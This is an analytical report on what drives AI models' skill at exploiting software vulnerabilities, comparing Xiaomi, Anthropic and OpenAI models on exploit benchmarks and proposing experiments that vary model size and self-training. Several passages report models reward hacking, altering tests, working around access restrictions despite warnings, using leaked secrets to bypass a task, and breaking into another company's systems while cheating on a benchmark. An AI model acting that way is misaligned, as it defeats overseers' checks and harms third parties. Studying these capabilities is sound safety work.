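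These scores are evidence against the simplest version of the general-skill answer. If exploitation followed directly from coding ability, two models this close on DeepSWE and ProgramBench should also be close on ExploitGym. The general-skill answer could still be right if heavy training on coding tasks brought the coding scores together but left a larger difference in underlying skill. In that case, ordinary coding benchmarks would be a poor guide to how well a model can exploit vulnerabilities.

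The RL runs alone do not account for these security scores, because Xiaomi followed them with a distillation stage in which specialised teacher models guided each model's output token by token. DeepSWE scores changed little between the end of RL and the finished models, with Pro losing 0.7 points and Flash gaining 2.2, but Xiaomi doesn't report how much distillation changed the exploit scores. If any of Flash's teachers were larger than Flash, some of its ability came from them.

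### Does practice also overtake size on exploits?

On DeepSWE, the smaller model after RL outscored the larger model, Pro, before RL. Xiaomi reports that both models improved on MiMo Cyber Bench during RL, but it gives only the finished models' results for ExploitGym and ExploitBench. The smaller model after RL would also have outscored Pro before RL on ExploitGym if Pro had then scored below 6.0%, and on ExploitBench if Pro had scored below 25.3%.

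MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the previous generation, provides some indirect evidence. It scored 0.2% on ExploitGym and 16.6% on ExploitBench, and Flash beats it on all five security tests. If the new Pro had started RL at MiMo-V2.5-Pro's level, Flash would have overtaken it.

However, the new Pro probably started higher. It scored 58.4 on DeepSWE before RL, compared with 19.0 for the finished older model. Most of the improvement between generations on that test therefore came before RL, and the new Pro's exploit scores may well have risen at the same time. Xiaomi could check this by running the two exploit tests on the checkpoints it saved before RL.

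The result also shows that comparisons between generations can be misleading. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 0.2% on ExploitGym and MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 17.8%. From those scores alone, a reader couldn't tell whether the gain came from a larger model, RL, the mid-training data, the worked examples, the final distillation, or several of these together.

### Security practice or coding practice

Security tasks made up 4% of Xiaomi's RL mixture, and coding made up 68%. The rest was tool use, visual design and following instructions in long contexts. If those shares hold within each step, about 63 of its 1,568 tasks were about security. At 16 attempts per task, that makes about 1,000 security attempts per step, or 30,000 over 30 steps.

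A single mixed run can't separate the effects of the two kinds of practice. The exploit scores might come partly from the crash-reproduction tasks, which are the closest in subject, or from the coding tasks, which were 17 times as common and also involve long sessions of trying things and reading errors. To separate the effects, Xiaomi would have to repeat the run without the security tasks and test both versions on exploits.

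Xiaomi came close to testing whether coding practice alone improves exploitation. To study a change in how it graded attempts, it ran RL on Flash with only coding tasks and measured the results on DeepSWE. It could also have evaluated those models on ExploitGym. If their exploit scores had risen, coding practice would have been the cause, because RL had included no other tasks.

The effect of direct security practice is clearer in Xiaomi's nine-billion-parameter model. Xiaomi started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 5.7% on a smaller version of MiMo Cyber Bench made up of crash-reproduction tasks. Training on data generated by the larger MiMo models raised the score to 31.3%. Xiaomi then made a separate copy for each subject and trained it with RL in that subject only. The security copy's score rose to 47.0%.

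At this size, practice on security tasks added 15.7 points after distillation had added 25.6. The test tasks resembled the training tasks and none required an exploit, so the result fits the earlier findings from experiments at fixed size. For the copy trained on coding, Xiaomi reports only coding test results. Running that copy on the security test would have taken little extra work and shown how much of the gain coding practice alone could produce.

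### Predicting scores from pretraining compute

Comparing two models can show that practice sometimes matters more than size, but not how scores change over a wide range of sizes. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 versions of language models from 2022 to 2026 and examined what the best post-trained models achieve at each level of pretraining compute.

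The highest score at a given level may be a fluke, so they estimated the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve to it,

$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta z)}},$$

where $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of the number of pretraining operations, $y_0$ is the lowest score, $L$ is how far the score can rise, and $a$ and $\beta$ set where the rise occurs and how steep it is. At $10^{24}$ operations, a little under a quarter of Flash's pretraining compute, the curve gives 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

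Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a curve fitted to models from one period still held for models from the next. It held on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, newer models scored higher than older ones with the same pretraining compute, so the curve kept moving up. Models without post-training were already close to the curve on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and instruction following.

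None of the six benchmarks tests security or programming, so the study provides no direct evidence about exploits. If exploitation behaves like a test of knowledge, pretraining compute should predict the best attainable score fairly well for years, but if it behaves like mathematics, the score attainable with the same compute will rise each year as developers improve their post-training. Exploitation seems more likely to behave like mathematics, because both involve long reasoning towards a result that a machine can check. Xiaomi's results support this, though only for crash reproduction and coding, where Flash caught up with a larger model or came close.

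The method has limits that would matter for security. Zhang and colleagues count only the compute used to pretrain the model itself, which for a distilled model leaves out the compute that went into its teacher. They also compare models that different developers made in different ways, and they don't claim that compute is the only cause of the differences. Their checks over time on the public leaderboard end in March 2025, before much of the long agent practice that went into models like MiMo-V2.6.

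Compute helped somewhat to predict later scores. On one of the study's two measures of error, a flat line that ignored compute had about a quarter more error than the S-shaped curve. Fitting a similar curve for exploitation would require a test that gives credit for intermediate steps, because otherwise most of the smaller models would score zero.

### Why months behind do not measure size

Comparisons between open and closed models sometimes stand in for comparisons of size, because many people assume closed models are larger. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

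A lag in months depends on how fast the leading models are improving as well as how far ahead they are. Suppose the best closed model can always handle tasks twice as long as the best open model can. The open model is eight months behind if the task length that closed models can handle doubles every eight months, but only four months behind if it doubles every four, even though the gap in ability is the same. The shorter lag that AISI found could therefore mean that open models narrowed the gap in ability, that closed models improved faster, or both.

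Even a real gain by the open models would not isolate the effect of size, because their developers may have enlarged them, given them more practice, or trained them on the output of closed models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes the open models as much cheaper to run, but this is weak evidence that they are smaller, because the price of a closed model includes its developer's profit.

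The gap also depends on the task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers a joint evaluation by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading US models on ExploitBench, where those models averaged 76.2%. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, it reproduced most of CyberGym's crashes. Like Flash, it is much closer to the leading models at triggering flaws than at exploiting them.

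The evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from working on exploits, so refusals don't explain its result. The Decoder raises distillation, or training on other models' answers, as a possible reason. Closed models often refuse to write complete exploits, so training data drawn from their answers would probably include many examples of ordinary programming and few complete exploits. A smaller size or less practice at exploitation would produce the same pattern, and the leading US developers do not publish their models' sizes.

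## What developers disclose about their strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI describe at length what their strongest models can do but disclose very little about how they made them. The evidence on scale and self-training therefore consists of test scores and a few sentences about training. Those sentences need careful reading because nobody outside the companies can check them.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

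Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. The table compares the two on tests that Anthropic reported in April and May.

| Test | What it counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Crashes reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| OSS-Fuzz projects | Crashes on the two mildest grades | 250 to 275 | 595 |
| OSS-Fuzz projects | Complete control of the program | 0 | 10 |
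| Firefox 147 | Working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym | Intended flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench | Flaws used to run code, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

The Firefox figures attracted the most attention. Opus 4.6 had produced its two exploits in several hundred attempts, and Anthropic then turned the trial into a fixed test, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. The model being tested received crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, sorted into 50 categories, and had to use one of the crashes to copy a secret to another directory. Anthropic ran five trials per category, 250 in all, without the browser's sandbox. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control 29 more times. If the 181 exploits came from the same 250 trials, the model succeeded in 72% of them.

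The ninetyfold increase overstates the gap in skill. Almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever category the trial started from, so the test was more like 250 attempts at one problem than 250 different problems. A model that can exploit either flaw and recognise it as the best candidate will succeed nearly every time. Mythos Preview could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and that unreliably.

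Anthropic repeated the test without the two favoured flaws, and Mythos Preview still did best. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Opus 4.6, did better without them. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet 4.6 had spent its effort on the two flaws because they looked promising, although it couldn't exploit either.

ExploitGym is a better measure of breadth because each task has its own flaw. Cheng and colleagues report 15 successes for one model and 157 for the other when only the intended flaw counts, a tenfold increase, and 36 and 226 when other flaws count too, a sixfold increase. Successes rose in all three groups of targets: ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. A moderate general improvement could produce the rise from 15 to 157. If an exploit took 20 equally hard steps, for example, reliability per step would need to increase from about 81% to 92%.

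The ExploitBench figure of 21 combines three runs per flaw in the plain harness with three more in which the harness prompted the model to keep working. The plain runs alone gave 18. Anthropic ran its own models on this test and passed the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results.

In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, nobody points the model to a flaw. Anthropic runs each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6's highest grade was 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview caused a handful of crashes at grades 3 and 4 and reached grade 5 on ten fully patched programs.

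In these results, the gap between models is wider for controlling a program than for crashing it, as it was between Xiaomi's larger and smaller models. Mythos Preview's odds of success were 2.4 times those of Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, which tests crashing, and about 12 times as high on ExploitGym, which tests control. CyberGym's faulty tasks may hide some of the difference between the strongest models, but not nearly enough to explain why the gap is so much wider on ExploitGym.

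In one set of external tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a particular simulated network from start to finish. It failed on a network that simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that the model surpassed earlier ones but could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

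### What "did not explicitly train" leaves open

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these capabilities. They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws.

Anthropic's statement would be false if the company had used reinforcement learning to reward Mythos Preview for working exploits. The statement is therefore good evidence against targeted exploit training, as far as a company's description of its own product can be. It is also consistent with the model's scores, which improved in many areas besides security.

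Anthropic's statement does not rule out practice on security tasks, because *explicitly* describes only the developer's aim. A large RL mixture may include security tasks that nobody chose in order to teach exploitation. Xiaomi's RL included crash reproduction but no exploit tasks, so Xiaomi could probably have said that it did not explicitly train its models to write exploits. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further than Anthropic did by reporting that the company didn't train the model on security-related tasks.

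Mythos Preview also seems to have learned partly from text about exploitation. When Anthropic asked it to exploit some known flaws in the Linux kernel, the model referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs of the same attacks. Such walkthroughs can't account for its exploits of flaws nobody had reported.

Anthropic's explanation supports the general-skill answer over the view that a model must practise exploitation. It doesn't favour scale over self-training, since either can improve coding, reasoning and autonomy. Mythos Preview also doesn't show what scale can do without practice, because Anthropic used RL to train it. The company describes screening a significant share of the transcripts from that training for bad behaviour.

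### Clues to size and training

Anthropic has not published Mythos Preview's parameter count or how much computation its pretraining took. The system card describes the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, so some distillation may have taken place. Anthropic doesn't say how much synthetic data it used or what that data covered. It also doesn't break down the "substantial" post-training that followed.

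The price of Mythos Preview is some evidence that it is larger than the later Claude Opus 5, since larger models cost more to run. Partners in the restricted release pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times what Anthropic charges for Opus 5. But a company can also charge more for a model that has no equal, so five times the price doesn't mean five times the size.

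Anthropic comes closest to naming a cause in a part of the system card about how fast its models are improving overall. The company combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, adapted from one by Epoch AI, and compares how fast its best models improved before and after a chosen date. With Mythos Preview included, the later rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date. Anthropic interviewed the people involved to find out whether its own AI models had sped up the research. It concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research done without much help from AI, and it withheld the details as sensitive.

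This suggests that Anthropic did more than make the model bigger, but it doesn't specify what. An advance might be a better method of pretraining or RL, or a technique that made it affordable to train a larger model. Each would count as human research.

The index supports one part of Anthropic's account, that the jump was general. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis that also starts from Epoch AI's index, argues that Anthropic made progress in two months that would normally take half a year or more. If only the security scores had risen, hidden security training would be a much more plausible explanation.

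### Models that Anthropic trained less on security

Anthropic has said more about how it tried to limit security ability in some of its later models. In its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company said that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. ITPro took this to mean that Anthropic had toned them down, but the quoted wording doesn't show that the efforts worked.

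The scores are mixed. Opus 4.7 exploited 7 intended flaws in ExploitGym, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, largely because it ended its attempts sooner. But on the smart-contract test, it was the only model besides Mythos Preview to exploit one of the 12 contracts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, interprets Anthropic's documents as showing that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 have similar security ability. The experiment, if it had any effect, may have affected the model's persistence more than its skill.

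In its July 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided training" the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still improved substantially on such tasks, and Anthropic credits the model's greater general ability. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the same explanation.

This is stronger evidence for general skill than the statement about Mythos Preview, because deliberately avoiding a kind of task leaves less room for accidental practice. It also suggests, but doesn't prove, that earlier models were trained on some security tasks, since a company has little reason to announce that it left out something it had never included.

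Opus 5 was nearly as good as another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, at finding vulnerabilities but much worse at exploiting them. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes this weakness partly to training that Anthropic avoided. If he is right, general skill can take a model most of the way to finding vulnerabilities, but exploiting them requires practice on security tasks.

The difference in size is at least as good an explanation. Xiaomi's two models, which shared an RL programme, were also about equal at reproducing crashes but far apart at exploits. Mowshowitz himself treats the Mythos models as bigger. A lack of general ability is a less convincing explanation, because he notes that Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many evaluations. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that it is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable general-access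 model, so general ability could still explain some of the gap.

Weighing these explanations requires knowing the sizes of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 and whether Mythos 5 practised on security tasks. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's parameter count, architecture or training methods.

Opus 4.8 shows a similar gap on a smaller test. According to gentic.news's summary of an Anthropic study of recently patched Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits, Opus 4.8 two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each. The one-exploit difference between Opus 4.8 and the two 4.6 models is too small to show whether leaving out security training held Opus 4.8 back.

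Anthropic is also less certain about causes than its shorter statements imply. It says that Claude Sonnet 5 is not optimized for cyber tasks and that any skill at them "likely emerges" from general capabilities. Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so it must be uncertain about which parts of that training produced the skill. Without a differently trained version to compare, it can only infer the answer, as outsiders do.

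### OpenAI's direct training on vulnerabilities

OpenAI at first gave an explanation much like Anthropic's. Its *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) says that general improvements also lead to jumps in capability, and advertises "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities".

Seven weeks later, in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI called the new model the first it had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities", which is a narrower task than exploiting them. In the announcement, OpenAI does not say whether the training used worked examples or RL, or how much of it there was.

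The table below compares GPT-5.3-Codex with its predecessor, though the comparison may not show what direct training adds. The first three rows come from the announcement and the rest from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, software issues | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 64.0% | 77.3% |
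| CTF challenges | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| CVE-Bench, flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, simulated network attacks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular, network attack challenges | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, vulnerability research and exploitation | 75% | 72% |

If training to identify vulnerabilities had driven the gains, the score in the last row should have risen most, but it fell by three points. A difference this small means little, because Irregular, an outside security company, ran the newer model in OpenAI's harness and the older one in Irregular's own. Still, the results show no large improvement on the challenges closest to what OpenAI trained for.

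The clearest gains came on Cyber Range, which simulates network attacks that take many steps at a command line. Terminal-Bench scores rose by 13 points over the same interval, and few of that benchmark's tasks concern security, so a general improvement in command-line work could explain much of the Cyber Range gain. OpenAI also describes GPT-5.3-Codex as combining the strengths of two earlier models, which makes the effect of security training even harder to isolate.

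One Cyber Range scenario suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex is better at exploitation than earlier models. The model had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy of the program, work out its flaw and take over the server. Earlier models succeeded only when testers supplied the necessary memory addresses, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without that help. However, this is a single scenario, and a pass requires only one success in 16 trials.

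The announcement reports a ten-point rise in CTF results, but the system card reports no material change on professional-level CTF problems, where a problem counts as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If the announcement's figure counts single attempts, the new model solves problems more reliably but can't solve many more of them, which is the pattern Yue and colleagues found for RL in general. But OpenAI may have used different sets of problems for the two figures.

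As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability. GPT-5.5 later exploited 120 intended flaws in ExploitGym, while Mythos Preview exploited 157. If GPT-5.5 received the same kind of direct training, and if Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview is accurate, a company that trains for security doesn't necessarily end up with the better exploit writer. The comparison doesn't measure how much such training improved GPT-5.5.

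### Could a model learn to exploit by accident?

Some outsiders suspect that developers trained their strongest models on exploits without disclosing it. Mythos Preview's behaviour can look like the result of repeated practice. In the Firefox test, the model settled on the same two flaws in trial after trial, out of 50 categories of crash, as an experienced attacker might.

A model's behaviour is poor evidence of how it was trained, though. A model that knew enough about memory and compilers could choose the same flaws without having practised, and the flaws were good candidates. Without a developer's record or a statement from someone who worked on the training, secret exploit training is conjecture, and for Mythos Preview it contradicts what Anthropic says.

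Another conjecture is consistent with Anthropic's statement. If the checkers for programming tasks have flaws, reinforcement learning can reward a model for getting round them, for example by altering the tests. Over thousands of tasks, the model would practise looking for things a system permits that its designer did not intend. Security researchers do much the same, so the model could learn part of their skill without anyone setting out to teach it.

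This would be self-training, since the model produces the successful attempts. It would also make coding practice hard to distinguish from security practice.

Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview during training and found reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the task. During early internal use, versions of the model also worked around restrictions on their access, sometimes after explicit warnings. Anthropic judged that these versions were trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal.

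In two Cyber Range test scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets that OpenAI's logging service had exposed by mistake and used them to bypass the intended problem. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a security benchmark.

None of this shows that finding loopholes in training made models better at exploiting vulnerabilities. The reverse could easily be true, because a model that is better at security will find more loopholes in its tests. When OpenAI closed the loophole in one of the two scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found the intended flaw and solved the problem properly. It already had the skill to do so, so its use of the loophole isn't evidence of where that skill came from.

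The skills also overlap only partly. Finding a password in a log or editing a test file takes persistence and noticing mistakes. A model learns little from these tasks about where data sits in memory, which the exploits in V8 and the Linux kernel depend on. Indirect learning is therefore a more plausible explanation for success on networks, where careless configuration is common, than for the jump on ExploitBench.

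Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview misbehaves less than Opus 4.6 on nearly every measure while exploiting far more software flaws. A developer can train a model to stop using loopholes without removing its ability to find them, so the final model's good behaviour is weak evidence about what it practised earlier. The conjecture that models get better at exploits by training on flawed tasks therefore remains reasonable but untested. It would gain support if a model trained on flawed tasks became better at exploits than a copy trained on the same tasks with the flaws repaired.

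### Why trends over time cannot name the cause

Anthropic and AISI both describe progress by how long a measure takes to double, but their measures differ too much for the doubling times to be compared. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that Claude's success rate had doubled in six months on Cybench and in four months on CyberGym. A success rate can't keep doubling for long, and by April Mythos Preview was solving all 35 of the Cybench problems that Anthropic ran, on every attempt.

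The amount of money stolen in simulation has no such ceiling, and on SCONE-bench it grew much faster. Cheng and colleagues found that it doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months since. At the second rate, the total would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. It exploited all 12 contracts, so the trend has little room to continue on this test.

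AISI's measure is more useful. It tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, which is growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. It later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year, and the newest models then exceeded that trend.

A trend like this shows how fast defenders need to prepare. It cannot show whether scale or self-training drove it, because developers increased both over the same months. Suppose the task length $H$ depends on pretraining compute $C$ and on the compute spent on RL, $R$, as

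$$H = k\,C^{a}R^{b},$$

where $k$ is a constant and $a$ and $b$ measure how much each input matters. If $C$ doubles every $T_C$ months and $R$ every $T_R$ months, the doubling time of the task length, $T_H$, follows from

$$\frac{1}{T_H} = \frac{a}{T_C} + \frac{b}{T_R}.$$

The trend gives only $T_H$. Suppose pretraining compute doubles every six months and RL compute every three. A doubling time of 4.7 months then fits equally well if RL contributes nothing ($a = 1.28$, $b = 0$), if pretraining contributes nothing ($a = 0$, $b = 0.64$), or with any mixture in between. More years of data along the same trend wouldn't separate the two contributions, because both inputs would still rise together.

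The shortening from 8 to 4.7 months is also hard to interpret. Developers may have expanded RL faster, started to train larger models, or found methods that made either more effective. Anthropic's remark about human research suggests the last of these for Mythos Preview. Task length also depends on how much computation testers let a model use on each task. In the outside tests that Anthropic reports, Mythos Preview's score was still rising when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would have raised the score without any change to the model.

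## What evidence would tell the two routes apart

To separate the effects of scale and self-training, an experimenter would have to vary the two independently.

### The crossed experiment

A laboratory could pretrain models of four sizes on the same kind of text, then make four copies of each and give each copy a different amount of self-training, from none to a great deal, for 16 combinations. The worked examples, practice tasks, checker, harness and token limit per test attempt would stay the same throughout. The test would use only flaws that became public after the training data ends. The pretraining text must leave out records of AI agents at work, because these would give even the copies with no self-training a kind of practice.

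If $p$ is the share of test flaws that a model exploits, its odds of success are $p/(1-p)$. A simple formula for the logarithm of those odds is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,x + c\,y + d\,xy.$$

Here $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, measured relative to the smallest model, so it is 0 for that model and 1 for one with ten times as much compute. $y$ is the logarithm of self-training compute, shifted so that it is 0 for a copy with no self-training. The coefficient $b$ measures the effect of scale without self-training, $c$ measures the effect of self-training on the smallest model, and $d$ measures how much the effect of self-training increases with pretraining compute.

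| Pattern in the results | Answer it supports |
|---|---|
| $b$ large, $c$ and $d$ near zero | Scale alone is enough |
| $c$ large, $b$ and $d$ near zero | Self-training at fixed size is enough |
| $b$ and $c$ large, $d$ near zero | Either route works without the other |
| $d$ large, $b$ and $c$ near zero | Each needs the other |
| Any of these, but equal coding skill brings equal exploit scores | General coding skill |

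A negative $d$ would mean that self-training helps smaller models more, so that practice can partly make up for size.

To test the general-skill answer, the laboratory needs a second set of copies that practise only ordinary programming. If general skill determines how often models exploit vulnerabilities, models with equal coding scores should do so equally often, whatever mix of size and practice produced those scores. Adding the coding score to the formula should then shrink $b$, $c$ and $d$ towards zero. The coding tests must be good, though, because Xiaomi's two models had similar coding scores but very different exploit results.

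The formula could also fit badly. If the smaller models never succeed during self-training, it will have no effect up to some model size and a large effect beyond it. Testing only two sizes would give a positive $d$ but not reveal the threshold, so the design has four.

The laboratory must also decide what "the same amount of self-training" means. A large model uses more compute per attempt, so a small model gets more attempts from an equal compute budget. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran one RL method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the largest one because it completed more training steps. Judging the attempts also uses compute, which *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes in its budgets. Judging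 exploits could use a considerable amount, because the checker has to run real software. It would be sensible to record both attempts and total compute, and to report results at equal attempts and at equal compute.

### Why the measure must come first

Whether scale and self-training reinforce each other can depend on how the experimenter measures the gain. In a hypothetical test, self-training raises the share of flaws a small model exploits from 2% to 12%, and the share a large model exploits from 8% to 40%. The large model gains more percentage points (32 versus 10), but the small model's score grows by a larger factor (six versus five).

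| Measure of the gain (invented scores) | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 32 |
| Increase in log-odds | 1.90 | 2.04 |
| Successes multiplied by | 6 | 5 |
| Fall in the failure rate | 10% | 35% |

The large model gains more than three times as many percentage points as the small one, so it looks as if the two routes strongly reinforce each other. But the gains are almost equal in log-odds, and the small model improves by a larger multiple. If the large model had ten times the pretraining compute of the small one and $y$ is 1 after training, the formula gives $b = 1.45$, $c = 1.90$ and $d = 0.14$, so the two routes would be nearly independent.

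The result is different again for the simplified exploit with 20 equally hard steps. Self-training would cut the small model's failure rate per step from 17.8% to 10.1%, a fall of 43%, and the large model's from 11.9% to 4.5%, a fall of 62%.

The right measure depends on the question. Percentage points are better for estimating how many more flaws an attacker could use, and log-odds or single steps are better for studying how learning works. But an experimenter who chooses the measure after seeing the scores can support almost any conclusion, so experimenters should state their choice in a plan published beforehand.

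The experiment must also be large enough to measure $d$. With one attempt at each of 898 flaws, as many as in ExploitGym, the 95% margin of error on the invented $d$ of 0.14 would be about ±0.58, giving a range of roughly −0.4 to 0.7. That margin assumes independent results and ignores chance differences between training runs, so the laboratory would need many attempts per flaw and several training runs of each combination.

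### The nearest experiment so far

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a crossed experiment in chess. They pretrained small language models on records of human games, showed them worked reasoning, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding only completely correct solutions. Their main comparison covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20 to 680 million parameters.

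They summarised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt as

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\bigl(\log_{10} C_{\mathrm{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the model's error in predicting moves after pretraining, $N$ its number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ the RL compute and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount. The function $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rose with pretraining, which corresponds to a positive $d$, and it depended more on the number of tokens than on the number of parameters. An experiment on exploits should therefore vary tokens and parameters separately instead of treating scale as one quantity.

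For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew. When the model had little pretraining, it was better to pretrain it further before starting RL. But when a model had 16 attempts per puzzle, RL added little, and extra pretraining often helped more. Shen and colleagues found a pattern similar to the chess formula in a one-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematics.

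These results favour the view that each route needs the other, but they may partly reflect how the gains were measured. Shen and colleagues measured gains in the share of puzzles solved. A stronger model that starts at 8% gains more on that measure than a weaker one that starts at 2%, even if the two gain equally in log-odds. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models learned more efficiently, with diminishing returns above 32 billion parameters. They measured the proportional fall in failures, which favours models that already succeed more often. Both teams could refit their data in log-odds without training new models.

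### Was the ability already there?

Before concluding that self-training gave a model a new ability, an experimenter should give the original model many attempts at exploiting the same vulnerabilities. If it succeeds once in a few hundred attempts, self-training has made an existing ability more reliable. If it always fails, the result is harder to interpret, and how to interpret it is part of the dispute over pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

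A score of zero in an ordinary harness is poor evidence that a model fresh from pretraining lacks the underlying skill, because the model may not know how to operate the harness. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, report that such models score near zero on repairing real software, even over very many attempts, because they cannot reliably call the tools. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, got much higher scores by changing the harness. They presented the work as a document for the model to continue, began it with a few steps from another model's attempt, and gave a short hint if the model repeated itself or gave up too early. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then solved 34% of SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts, with its parameters unchanged.

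Yu and colleagues had models without post-training take over a stronger model's successful attempts just before the step that first made the tests pass. They ranked ten such models by the share of tasks each could finish from there, and the order almost exactly matched that of their post-trained versions on the full tasks. This method works well for choosing which model to train further, but it is weaker evidence that a model already had the whole ability, because the stronger model had done most of each task.

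Testing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, can show when an ability appeared. Qin and colleagues did this with a model of 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10.2% to 27.3% during the pretraining stage that introduced records of agents' work, and only to 30.7% over the next two stages. Someone who tested only the finished pretrained model might have attributed its score to its size. However, the timing alone can't identify the cause, because the same stage also quadrupled the length of text the model was trained to handle.

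### Taking one ingredient away

A laboratory can also test whether a model needs security practice by training two copies that differ only in their RL tasks. One copy's training would include security tasks, and the other's would replace them with the same amount of ordinary coding. If the second copy exploited as many flaws as the first, the model would not have needed security practice. If it exploited fewer but coded equally well, the strong form of the general-skill answer would be wrong.

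Existing results make some loss likely. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics improved code writing only marginally, and Li and colleagues found that coding practice did not reliably carry over to CTF exercises. Anthropic did something similar when it tried to limit the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7, a model whose coding improved greatly according to The Decoder. Anthropic also avoided training Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, yet with safeguards off it did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of the company's cyber tests. Anthropic has not reported on a copy of either model trained without these restrictions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the restrictions reduced the models' cyber skills.

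Removing security text from the pretraining data would test how much that text contributes to a model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities. The test should compare a model trained without the text to an otherwise identical model trained with it, before and after self-training. If the filtered model starts out worse but ends up equal, the text gave only an early advantage. If it stays worse, then self-training can't replace the text, at least with the amount of training used.

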